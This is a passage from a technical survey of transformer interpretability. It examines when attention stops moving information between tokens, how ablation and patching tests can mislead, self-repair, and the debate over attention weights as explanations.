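Most of the useful information about $D$ arrives by layer 1, and the rest by layer 3, so later layers are not needed to supply it when the early ones work. But the last two rows show that the models can often recover when they cannot read $D$ in the early layers, presumably by reading it later.

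The end point gives no information about $N$ and $B$, because their paths to the answer stayed open. A search for a smaller set of sufficient connections suggested that $N$, $B$ and $D$ travel to the answer positions separately and combine only there. Similarly, Llama-3-8B can move three numbers to the last token and add them there.

Darade and Thorat also found that the answer positions get the value of $D$ from the $D$ token, not the quotient $N/B^{D}$, although a linear probe could read the quotient from the vectors at that token. In every layer, they replaced what the answer positions read from the token with what those positions would have read in another prompt. If the other prompt differed only in $N$ or $B$, the answers did not change. If it differed only in $D$, the models gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time.

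### Larger models

The boundary near the middle of the network also appears in tests on newer and larger Llama models. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and ten school mathematics problems. They skipped one whole layer at a time, both attention and MLP, for all tokens up to a chosen point in the text, and measured how much the computation at later tokens changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had hardly any effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers at the top.

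This shows that the second half writes little that later tokens use. As with freezing, it does not show that later tokens have stopped taking in information from earlier ones. Skipping one layer at a time can also hide a contribution that several layers share.

Another of their experiments avoids the first problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced one token's entire vector after a given layer with an average over many tokens and problems, and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. From that layer on, other tokens cannot receive any information specific to the ablated one. In an arithmetic prompt, every token mattered until about the middle of the network, and none mattered much after that. This agrees well with a boundary at layer 16 of 32, although the evidence comes from individual prompts. In a question requiring two steps of factual reasoning, the pattern was less clear, but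 replacing tokens in the second half again had little effect.

Csordás and colleagues found that the layers that affected later tokens were no deeper for harder problems. They compared mathematics problems of different difficulty and factual questions with different numbers of steps, using 20 examples of each kind. We might have expected harder problems to need more layers of mixing, because a later step has to wait for the result of an earlier one.

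### Copying a name from the prompt

Copying is a clear case where attention in the second half of a language model does more than these results might suggest. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They gave it prompts such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name, using 100 names in five templates.

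First, they removed attention to the name in eight consecutive layers at a time, setting the relevant weights to zero after the softmax so that the weights on other tokens did not increase. Removing this attention in the first half of the network caused few or no failures. Removing it just past the midpoint or at the end caused the most. Between those two places, near layer 24, removing it did almost no harm in four of the five templates.

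They then tested whether a few layers were enough by themselves. The procedure uses three runs:

1. Run the prompt with the real name up to the start of the chosen window, and save the vector at the name.
2. Run a prompt with an unrelated token in place of the name, insert the saved vector at the start of the window, and save the last token's vector at the end of it.
3. Insert that vector into a new run without the name, and let the model finish its answer.

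The last token can therefore read the name only within the window. The model never produced the name with windows of 8, 10 or 12 layers in its first half. With 8-layer windows, success peaked around layer 20, dropped sharply around layer 24 and recovered towards the end. Windows of 12 layers near the end worked best.

He and colleagues conclude that copying relies on two separate groups of layers in the second half. The sufficiency test used only one-token names. The experimenters also dropped prompts that already gave a wrong name or garbled text when the other words in the prompt could not attend to the name, which eliminated one of the five templates. The two tests therefore cover somewhat different prompts, but they agree on the location of both groups.

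He and colleagues did not run a cut-off test, but their results suggest that the model would probably fail with any cut-off before the final few layers. Removing only the last token's attention to the name in the last eight layers often caused errors, and ablating all attention in those layers would remove it too.

Early attention also matters for copying. When the words after the name could not attend to it, the model often gave another name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two templates it often gave a wrong answer altogether, because the last token attended much less to the name. Restoring the last token's attention weights fixed almost all of these errors. Letting those words attend to the name in only layers 5 and 6 also recovered many correct answers.

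When the last token could attend to those words but not to the name, the answer was almost always wrong, so the words did not store the name. They seem to help later layers find the name, which those layers then copy. The early mixing therefore affects queries and keys, and the late mixing supplies the content.

Tests on ordinary text can easily miss this need for late attention. *GatePrune* (2025) removed attention from 13 of a LLaMA model's 40 layers and describes deep attention layers as functionally inert. The pruned model predicted Wikipedia text about as well as models pruned by methods that use sample data. However, comparing pruned models with each other doesn't show how much worse they are than the original model, and an average over all tokens can hide large errors on the few that require copying.

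Long prompts may change which layers do the copying. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) searched Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and images, for the attention heads that retrieve a planted item from a long prompt. The heads it identified with 8,000-token prompts only partly overlapped with those for 128,000-token prompts, and the two sets were distributed differently across layers. Masking the short-prompt heads still lowered retrieval in prompts of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens to 9.1% for text and 0% for images, so many of the same heads matter at both lengths. The experiment did not measure where mixing ends, but the difference in layers means that an end point measured on short prompts may not hold for long ones.

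### Do early layers read only nearby text?

The athlete study also examined whether early layers generally process nearby text, with distant text processed in later layers. If so, the assembly of names in layers 0 and 1 would be one example of a wider pattern.

They took passages from a large collection of text and ran the model on each one twice, once on the whole passage and once on only the last few tokens. All residual streams have a large component in common, so they subtracted the average vector. They then compared the final token's residual stream in the two runs at each layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

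When only the last five tokens were kept, the similarity was highest in the earliest layers, fell gradually until about layer 10, and then mostly levelled off. Even in the early layers it was below 1, and keeping ten tokens usually didn't bring it close to 1. With only the current token and a start marker, it was much lower, even after layer 0. Early layers therefore take in a lot of nearby text but also some from further back, which the researchers call a soft specialisation.

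After layer 0, words and word fragments barely changed when the model was given only ten tokens, while punctuation changed much more. The researchers suggest that the model has to combine a fragment with its neighbours before it can do much with the fragment, but can start adding information from the rest of the text to a comma immediately.

One reader objected that the curves for five and ten tokens fall together, which suggests that the model reads both distances in the same layers. The researchers replied that both distances are short and that their hypothesis was about text perhaps 100 tokens back. Truncating at 50 or 100 tokens would test the hypothesis more directly.

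Lad and colleagues found a similar gradual pattern in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, whose early layers put more attention weight on the previous five tokens than later layers do.

The truncation experiment cannot show where mixing ends. It measures how much a vector changes, and that change may not matter for the prediction. Later layers can also enlarge an earlier difference without reading any more tokens. But the experiment is a reason not to generalize the athlete result to all text. Two layers were nearly enough to combine the parts of a name, while distant context was still changing the vectors in layers 2 to 10.

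### Why the end points differ

The table compares the main results, with layers counted from 0.

| Model | Task | Token | Intervention | Where mixing can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, 32 layers | Athlete's sport | End of the name | Mean ablation | After layer 1, with a small loss |
| Llama-3-8B, 32 layers | A+B+C | Last token | Averages in early layers, masking in later ones | After layer 16 |
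| Llama-3-8B, 32 layers | Adding two numbers | Last token | Zero ablation | Probably after layer 16 |
| Llama2-7B, 32 layers | Questions about a passage | Last token | Skipping attention | After about 27 layers |
| Llemma-7B | Single-digit sums | Last token | Skipping attention | No safe cut-off |
| Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | Copying a name | Last token | Removing attention to the name | Within the last eight layers |

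Much of the gap between the first row and the others comes from the choice of token. A cut-off test at "of" instead of "Brett" would have given a late end point for the same model and fact. Similarly, in the video model that Suharitdamrong and colleagues studied, information moves from the video and its sound to the words of the question in the middle layers, then to the last token in the late layers.

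The task also limits the layers at which the last token can read from earlier tokens. It cannot read a result before an earlier token has computed it, and it needs enough layers afterward to finish any remaining computation. Numbers that must be added have to arrive many layers before the end, while a name that only needs to be copied can arrive near the end. This explanation fits the results for Llama-3 and Qwen3, but those studies differ in model and intervention as well as task.

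*recall and regurgitation in gpt2* used causal tracing to compare two tasks within GPT-2. Causal tracing adds noise to a token, then restores the original vectors at one place at a time to see where they matter. For memorised passages, information moved to the last token mostly around layers 10 to 15, while for factual questions it moved around layer 30. The later transfer makes sense if the model has to look up the fact at the subject's name before it can move the answer.

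Some of the remaining differences come from the interventions, as the gap between freezing and skipping in Llemma shows. Masking one connection, as Darade and Thorat did, can give an early end point even though tokens are still exchanging other information.

Models also differ on the same task. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze the earlier tokens in a task that asked questions about a passage, Llama2-7B matched its usual score from about layer 20, Yi-6B from layer 25 and Mistral-7B only from layer 30. All three have 32 layers and nearly the same number of parameters.

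## When does the test give the wrong answer?

A model can fail the test even though the position already held all the information it needed. The ablation may have removed processing that doesn't move information between tokens, or given later layers inputs too unlike their usual ones. Llemma's chance-level score on sums may be an example. A model can also pass while its later attention layers are still bringing in relevant information.

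### When attention reads its own position

Replacing an attention output removes what a token reads from its own position as well as what it reads from other tokens. In the two-bit model, suppose that attention in layer 1 copies $a$ to the second token as before, but stores $a+b$ in entries of the vector that the MLP doesn't read. A head in layer 2 then reads only its own position and moves the sum into the entries that MLP layer 3 uses. With the cut-off at layer 2, mean ablation gives the MLP the average sum, 1, on every prompt. The output is therefore always 1, and accuracy falls to 50% even though both bits had already reached the second token.

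Google DeepMind found that head L16H20 at "Brett" usually attends to its own position, and later heads use the signal it writes there. Ablating attention at "Brett" from layer 2 onward would remove that signal, which could lower the accuracy of the model's ordinary next-token predictions. The drop would look like missing information about the name. The team's classifier avoids this problem because it applies the head's matrices directly to the vector entering layer 16.

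L16H20 mostly reads what MLP layers have written at the name, but it also uses the output of a few earlier heads that attend from the last name token to itself. The ablation removed those heads' variation between athletes too, which may explain some of the classifier's small loss in accuracy.

As a control, the experimenter can let each position attend only to itself and the first token from the cut-off layer onward. Mamidanna and colleagues call this "self-peeking". They define a set $K_t$ of positions that position $t$ may read and mask the rest. Numbering positions from 1, the control uses

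$$K_t = \{1, t\}.$$

The first token stays visible because many heads use it as an attention sink. Its vector is the same in all prompts that begin with it, so the final vector at $t$ is still a fixed function of $x_t^k$, and passing this control proves the same thing as passing with mean ablation. But the prompts need to start with the same token, such as a start marker. If the prompt were only "George Brett", the first token would be "George", and "Brett" could still get information from it in the later layers, which the control is meant to prevent.

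Masking can also disturb the model. If a head normally gives 0.6 of its weight to the first token, 0.1 to its own position and 0.3 to the others, masking changes the first two weights to about 0.86 and 0.14. The head now writes 43% more from both positions. It helps to compare the two interventions at the same cut-off:

| Mean ablation | Attention to self and first token only | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
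| Pass | Pass | The position had enough information |
| Fail | Pass | It had enough, and the ablation failed for another reason |
| Pass | Fail | It had enough, and the masking disrupted the model |
| Fail | Fail | Information was missing, or both interventions disrupted the model |

The control is probably most useful for late cut-offs. Llama-3-8B could still add when Mamidanna and colleagues applied this attention mask to its upper layers, but not when they applied it to the early ones. They think restricting early attention produces vectors unlike any the model normally processes.

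### Small errors across many layers

The athlete test replaced 14 attention outputs with their averages before the readout, in layers 2 to 15, so errors can add up even if a single replacement may do little harm. Suppose each replacement shifts the vector at "Brett" by an irrelevant error of length 1. The total error has length about $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.7$ if the errors point in unrelated directions, and 14 if they all point the same way. The MLP layers also process the shifted vectors and may enlarge the errors.

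Normalisation can distort the test even when outputs are replaced with their averages, because it can strengthen the signals that remain. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the vector. The final normalisation then divides the vector by a smaller factor, which leaves everything else in it slightly stronger. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this factor while ablating one head in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Among the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct prediction, mean ablation reduced the factor on 98.75%. If 14 layers each strengthened the remaining signals by 2%, the combined increase would be 32%.

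However, ablating many heads does not always cause serious damage. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identified 443 of the 1,024 heads in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia as involved in continuing repeated text. Mean-ablating these heads removed 97.1% of the model's gain from seeing a block of random tokens again, while mean-ablating the same number of other heads removed only 2.9%. This suggests that the damage depended on which heads were ablated rather than how many. The comparison is weaker evidence about the cut-off test because the two groups were distributed differently across layers.

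The shape of the accuracy curve also helps. When accuracy jumps between two neighbouring cut-offs, as it did in Yan's addition experiment, one attention layer probably moves essential information. We would expect accumulated error to produce a gradual slope, but information arriving over several layers would produce one too.

Another check is to compare the vector at "Brett" in the ablated and intact runs. If these two vectors are further apart than the intact vectors for two different athletes, a failure is weak evidence of missing information. Rushing and Nanda also suggest keeping normalisation factors at their intact values during an ablation. This removes the change in scale, but the factors can carry a little information from later attention because they come from the intact run. Fixing them is therefore better for diagnosing a failure than for establishing a pass.

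### How can accuracy stay the same while loss rises?

Accuracy can stay the same when we ablate later attention that repeats information or strengthens an answer that is already the most probable, as in the model with two half-copies. Loss is sensitive to both kinds of attention. For one prompt, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

Suppose the model chooses between three sports for George Brett, and later attention normally adds 2.5 to the score for baseball.

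| | Baseball | Basketball | Football | Probability of baseball | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 94% | 0.07 |
| Later attention ablated | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 55% | 0.60 |
| Slightly more damage | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 40% | 0.92 |

The ablation makes the loss about nine times as large, but baseball still has the highest score. If the same thing happened for every athlete, accuracy would stay at 100%. The much smaller change between the last two rows makes the answer wrong.

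When Google DeepMind ablated the connections between MLP layers in the athlete model, loss changed much more than accuracy. Removing one of several components that contribute to the same answer rarely changes the model's top answer, so the team considers loss the more reliable measure of a component's importance.

For example, mean-ablating the baseball neuron raises the loss on baseball players by an amount equivalent to the probability of the correct answer falling from about 85% to 75%. Baseball could easily remain the top answer for nearly all of these players.

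The loss can also rise when the ablation removes no information. If the ablation halved all three scores in the first row, the probability of baseball would fall to 74% and the loss would rise to 0.31, but doubling the scores would restore the original prediction exactly. The experimenter can check for this by multiplying all scores by a single number, fitted on separate prompts, before computing the loss. If this removes most of the increase, the ablation mainly changed the model's confidence.

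### Prompts that need later attention

The test set may also leave out the inputs for which later attention matters. In "the statistician Michael Jordan", the "Jordan" token needs information from "statistician" to identify the right person. A model might combine "Michael" and "Jordan" in layers 0 and 1 but not gather information from "statistician" until layer 10. A test on basketball players would miss the later step, just as Zhou and colleagues' prompts without "not" did not reveal that later attention was harming answers about negation.

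Google DeepMind's filter makes this more likely, because athletes whose sports the model predicts confidently probably have easier names. Even within the test set, average accuracy can hide complete failure on a small group. If 60 of the 1,500 athletes had long names that needed a third layer of mixing, the model could get all 60 wrong and still score 96%. Reporting accuracy separately by name length would reveal these failures.

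### Self-repair

After an ablation, later components often change their output in ways that partly compensate for the damage. Researchers first noticed this self-repair on narrow tasks and when removing whole layers. Rushing and Nanda tested whether it also happens on ordinary text when only one attention head is ablated.

They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens for most of their models. For each token, they measured the head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token without help from later components. They then compared the change in this direct effect with the change in the actual score:

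$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, other parts of the model have compensated for the remaining 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in models ranging from a 160-million-parameter Pythia to Llama-7B. On average the repair was incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

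They identified two contributing mechanisms. One is the change in normalisation. If the factor is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, and no other component responds, then

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If the original score is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$, the score changes by $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$. Normalisation offsets 0.19 of the lost 0.5 by enlarging everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but say the figure is only a rough guide.

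In the other mechanism, some MLP neurons normally cancel part of what the head writes, and they stop when the head's signal disappears. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the strongest neuron in the final MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved varied between prompts.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition is the general explanation, and that the components involved do not switch on in response to damage. They used pairs of true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each of four models that carried over half of the true-or-false signal. They then set these neurons to different strengths $\lambda$, where 1 is the intact value, 0 is the midpoint between the two statements and −1 is the value from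 the opposite statement. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of most later components they tested followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

For example, a component whose own contribution is 1 and whose slope $\gamma$ is −2 contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is absent. The component follows the same rule in both cases, but an experimenter who made only these two measurements might think the ablation had activated a backup.

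Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable slope for 68 of the 81 components that the signal could reach, and the slope was negative for 52 of them. They had selected components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion may differ for other components. Their fitted lines also predicted responses at intermediate strengths not used in the fit. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. The earlier figure of 30% came from a study that used different tasks and measured different effects, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other.

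### Which compensation does joint ablation rule out?

If attention heads are compensating for one another, removing a few at a time makes each look less important than it is. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. In the intact model, the correct name scored 2.57 higher than the competing name. Ablating the three heads mainly responsible for this margin changed it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times the summed damage of ablating each separately.

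Compensation also occurs in the model used for the athlete study. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that retrieve the correct name in six Pythia models. They chose sets of heads that made similar direct contributions.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Actual fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.797 | −0.067 |
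| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 |

The smallest model ended up with a slightly larger margin than before, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model recovered a little under half of the loss. When Gupta and colleagues fixed selected backup heads in that model at their outputs from the intact model, the margin fell by 1.316, nearly three times as much as when those heads could respond.

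In the cut-off test, no attention head can compensate for another at token positions where the experimenter has replaced the attention output, because heads before the cut-off have already run and every attention output after it is a constant. But if the experimenter ablates attention only at "Brett" and uses the next-token prediction at "of", the later heads at "of" still run and can compensate.

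MLP layers can compensate for the ablated attention in either version of the test. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds 1 to the correct answer's score and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first component also removes this response, so the score falls by only 0.3. If the first component is an ablated attention head and the second is an MLP layer, the test will understate the head's direct contribution. Normalisation can hide part of that contribution in the same way.

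If the model passes because its MLP layers respond differently under ablation, the vector at "Brett" still contained enough information. The MLP layers at that position receive only this vector and the constants, so they cannot recover information about "George" that had not already arrived. But we can no longer use the small drop in accuracy to infer how much later attention contributes in the intact model, or whether the intact model reaches its answer by the same computation.

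The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* could help identify which MLP layers are compensating. It compares the effect of ablating a component in the intact model with the effect of ablating it after the main components have been removed. If ablating an MLP layer has a much larger effect in the second case, that layer is probably compensating. Gong and colleagues tested the method only on attention heads, where it ranked known backup heads above other heads much more reliably than measurements of the intact model did.

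Holding the MLP layers' outputs at the values they had before ablation would also show how much those layers respond to the ablation. But it would invalidate the cut-off test, because those outputs may already contain information that later attention brought to the position.

### A protocol for the test

A more reliable version of the test combines these checks:

1. **Divide the prompts.** Use one set to compute the averages and choose a cut-off, and another to report the result. Gupta and colleagues chose their ablations on 1,000 prompts and measured their effects on 2,000 new ones. Both sets used the same 30 templates, so it is worth holding out some templates as well.
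2. **Sweep the cut-off.** Report accuracy and loss for every layer, and show results separately for groups such as short and long names. If several training runs of the model are available, repeat the test on each. When Darade and Thorat masked one input from layer 2 onward, accuracy ranged from 82.5% to 95.8% across three runs.
3. **Add a surname-only baseline.** Ablating attention from layer 0 measures what the model's MLP layers can do with "Brett" alone. Because this ablation may also disrupt the MLP layers, train a separate classifier on surnames and use the higher score. If the baseline is 55%, the intact model scores 100% and the ablated model scores 94%, the ablated model keeps $(94-55)/(100-55) \approx 87\%$ of the benefit of the other tokens.
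4. **Compare replacements.** Repeat the sweep with optimal constants and with attention limited to the same position and the first token. A pass on new prompts with any of these is enough to show that the information had arrived, as long as the replacement brings in nothing specific to the prompt.
5. **Patch vectors from other inputs.** Leave attention running, and replace the vector at an earlier token with its vector from another prompt at the chosen cut-off. Measure whether the readout changes.

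The last step tests whether the intact model is still using information from an earlier position. For "George Brett", the experimenter could replace the vector entering layer 2 at "George" with the one at "Tim" from "Tim Duncan". The vector at "Brett" is still unchanged there, so any later change at "Brett" must come through attention in layer 2 or above. If the answer and the loss stay the same across many replacement names, later attention probably takes little useful information from that position. The experimenter should then repeat the patch for every other position that could matter, including those in the golf example.

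Patching can detect mixing that mean ablation misses. In the model where attention layers 0 and 1 each copy half of $a$, mean ablation from layer 1 left accuracy at 100%. If the experimenter replaces the first token's vector just before layer 1 with one that has the opposite value of $a$, the second token receives half of the original value from layer 0 and half of the opposite value from layer 1. Its output is then 0.5 on every prompt, so the readout does no better than chance.

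Patching more than one layer may be necessary to see the full effect. Darade and Thorat replaced what their answer positions read from the digit-position token only in layer 1, where masking had done the most damage. The models gave the other prompt's answer 67.6% of the time and kept the original answer 25.1%. Replacing it in every layer had switched nearly all the answers, so attention in other layers had also been supplying the digit's position.

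## Can attention patterns show that mixing has finished?

Attention patterns are much easier to collect than ablation results, because one run of the intact model gives the weights of every head. They can support an ablation result but cannot replace it, because an attention weight measures only how strongly a head reads from a position. What the head writes, and whether later layers use it, depend on other parts of the model. For example, "Brett" could still be taking in information from "George" after layer 1 even if no head at "Brett" gives "George" more than a few percent of its attention in those later layers.

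Attention patterns alone would show that mixing has finished only if every later head gave exactly zero weight to every other position. A softmax never does this, because an exponential is always positive.

### How the athlete study used patterns

Google DeepMind measured how much each component at the token "of" directly changed the sports' scores, then plotted the attention patterns of the six heads with the largest effects. These heads mostly attended to the last token of the name, and otherwise usually to the start marker or a line break, which the team calls "resting" positions. Some also gave noticeable weight to "plays", "sport" or "golf".

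The attention patterns helped the team conclude that the vector at the athlete's name already contained the sport. The team also needed the measured effects to show this, because a head can read from an athlete's name without writing anything about sport.

L21H9, the second most important head, relied on the signal that L16H20 writes at the name. To find this, the team had to replace one component's output at a time along the path through L21H9 to the final scores. A plot of L21H9's attention pattern would show only that the head reads from that token.

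In another case, measurements confirmed a hypothesis drawn from the attention patterns. The team had sorted its prompts by sport, and the plots suggested that some heads were active only for certain sports. When the team split the measured effects by sport, head L19H24 mattered consistently only for baseball players, and L22H17 only for basketball players and some baseball players.

The team reported that, at the name itself, most heads in the later layers did not particularly attend to earlier name tokens, which it described as "strengthening the case for ablating them". The evidence that mixing was largely complete came from the ablation, which reduced accuracy only slightly. A few exceptions among the 448 heads in layers 2 to 15 could also be enough to carry a first name.

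### A small weight can make a large contribution

A head's output is a weighted sum, so the length of what it writes from position $s$ to position $t$ is the weight multiplied by the length of the transformed vector:

$$\lVert A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V \tilde{x}_s \rVert = A_{t,s}\, \lVert W_O W_V \tilde{x}_s \rVert$$

Suppose a head at "Brett" reads only from the start marker and "George".

| Position | Attention weight | Length of transformed vector | Length of contribution |
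|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "George" | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 |

"George" gets one ninth of the marker's weight but contributes more than five times as much. In a plot of the pattern, this head would seem to do almost nothing except attend to the start marker. The numbers are invented, but many attention sinks do have unusually short value vectors.

Small weights can also add up across heads. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia has 960 heads from layer 2 onward. Suppose 50 of them each gave "George" a weight of 0.02, and the vectors they weighted all had length 2 and pointed in the same direction. Each head would contribute a vector of length only 0.04, but together they would contribute one of length 2, which someone looking at the heads one by one would miss.

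The length of a contribution does not show how much information it carries either. If the head in the table wrote the same vector for every first name, its contribution of 0.5 would not help later layers distinguish "George" from "Jimmy".

### What the position being read already contains

A position may already hold information that earlier layers copied from other tokens. Suppose an early head has copied "Ken" to "Griffey" in the name "Ken Griffey Jr". If a head at "Jr" reads from "Griffey" in layer 5, it might be bringing in the first name for the first time, or repeating information that "Jr" already had. Its attention weight could be the same in both cases.

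*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* studied BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions, and found that information about whether a noun was singular or plural reached the verb position mostly through other tokens. Accuracy fell by up to about 40% when the experimenters stopped every token from attending to the noun, but by about 10% when they blocked only the verb position's attention to it. Someone looking only at the direct attention weights between noun and verb would therefore have missed most of the transfer.

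The same study found where the transfer ends without using attention weights. The experimenters erased the directions that encode singular or plural at one position in one layer. Erasing them at the noun reduced accuracy only up to layer 8, while erasing them at the verb reduced it only after layer 9. These results make sense if the verb position has received the information by about layer 8, after which the noun position no longer matters.

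*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention weights in text classifiers correlated more strongly with the importance of the intermediate vectors they apply to than with the importance of the original words. A weight on the "Griffey" position applies to whatever information that position holds at that layer, which may be much more than the word "Griffey".

### What later layers do with the output

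A head can also copy information that nothing uses. In the two-bit model, suppose a head in layer 3 gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and copies $a$ to the second token again, after MLP layer 2 has computed the answer. If the readout doesn't use the entries the head writes to, ablating the head leaves accuracy at 100%. The pattern correctly shows that the head reads from another token, but the information is no longer necessary for the task.

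Heads with similar attention patterns can have opposite effects. Olsson and colleagues measured how strongly each head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and separately whether the head raises the attended token's logit, which they call copying. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored high for the attention pattern but negative for copying. These heads attended to the token that would continue the repeated text but made the model less likely to predict it.

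Some heads matter mainly because they change where later heads attend, as in the two-head mechanism for continuing repeated text. Suppose a text mentions "George Brett" and later reaches "George" again. An early head has copied "George" to the "Brett" position, so a later head at the second "George" can attend to "Brett" and raise its score as the next token. Olsson and colleagues call this later head an induction head.

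If the induction head can read ten positions with equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.1. If the copied information adds 3 to the score for "Brett", its weight rises to

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+9} \approx 0.69.$$

The induction head now attends strongly to "Brett", but its pattern doesn't show that this depends on information from the first "George". The early head's pattern shows that it read from the first "George", but we can't tell from this whether its output would redirect another head. Words after a name can guide later attention in a similar way, as He and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B when it copied names.

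### The dispute over attention as explanation

Starting in 2019, researchers debated the related question of whether attention weights explain the predictions of text classifiers. In many of these classifiers, a recurrent network processes the words in order, and a single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the resulting vectors. When such a model classifies a film review as positive, it is natural to treat the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

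Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this interpretation partly by comparing attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. They used the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's vector, and the change in the output when they left the word out. The attention weights correlated only weakly with both measures, although the two measures agreed well with each other.

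Jain and Wallace then changed the weights of trained models, first by shuffling them at random and then by searching for the most different weights that barely changed the output. If $\alpha$ is the original set of weights and $\hat{y}(\alpha)$ the resulting prediction, the search looks for

$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha'), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

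JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) and TVD (total variation distance) measure how far apart two probability distributions are. For many examples, the search found attention weights that were very different from the original ones but gave almost the same output. Jain and Wallace argued that both sets were therefore equally plausible explanations of the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero from largest to smallest, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and counted how many they had to remove before the classifier changed its decision. They often needed to remove fewer when they used gradients to choose the order, so the largest weights were not reliably the ones that mattered most.

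Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. Their search could choose any weights for each example separately, including weights that no trained model would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a second model to match the first model's predictions on every example while making its attention as different as possible. Even when this worked, the second model's weights were less useful than the first model's as a guide for a simpler classifier. They concluded that the earlier results had not ruled out attention as an explanation.

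*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objected to this test because a second model that must repeat the first one's mistakes will tend to rely on the same patterns in the data, and so end up with similar attention. This would make attention look more constrained than it is. The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports training such models for classification, but failing to get different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

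Both sides were asking which words matter to a prediction, not whether tokens are still exchanging information. Jain and Wallace's result does not mean that their classifiers could do without attention. The altered weights still combined vectors from the whole text, and the recurrent network had already spread information between neighbouring words, so different weights could retrieve much the same information. But the dispute shows why a plot of attention weights is weak evidence without an intervention on the model.

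### What recent work has added

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, asked whether a head's attention pattern predicts the effect of ablating it. They ablated each head in turn and measured the change in how well the model's word probabilities predicted human reading times. They compared this change with two scores for the head's pattern. One was its attention to the token that would continue a repeated sequence, and the other was how often its strongest attention linked grammatically related words.

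More than half of the model checkpoints showed no significant correlation between the repetition score and the effect of ablation on reading times. The correlations that did appear tended to have opposite signs in the GPT-2 and Pythia models. A 70-million-parameter Pythia model at one stage of training had a correlation of 0.7 on one set of reading times, but this was one of 200 correlations, covering five models, five stages of training and four sets of reading data.

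Aoyama and Wilcox report that no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. This is surprising, because a correlation of 0.7 across that model's 48 heads should easily remain significant. The change of sign between model families is a better reason to doubt that these scores predict a head's effect. Fit to human reading times is also an unusual measure of that effect, and the scores might predict other effects better.

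*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested. It notes that most earlier studies used classifiers and measured how sensitive their outputs were to changes in attention. For text-generating models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, it proposes a more direct test, in which experimenters shift attention towards chosen tokens, verify that 16 to 24% of the total weight has moved, and check whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Verifying the shift matters because an unchanged output would mean little if the weights had barely moved.

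### Measuring what a head writes

The simplest improvement on a raw weight is to multiply it by the length of the transformed vector, as in the example with 0.09 and 0.5. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this measure in 2020 and found that, for frequent tokens, larger attention weights tended to go with shorter vectors. Raw weights therefore overstate how much these tokens contribute to a head's output.

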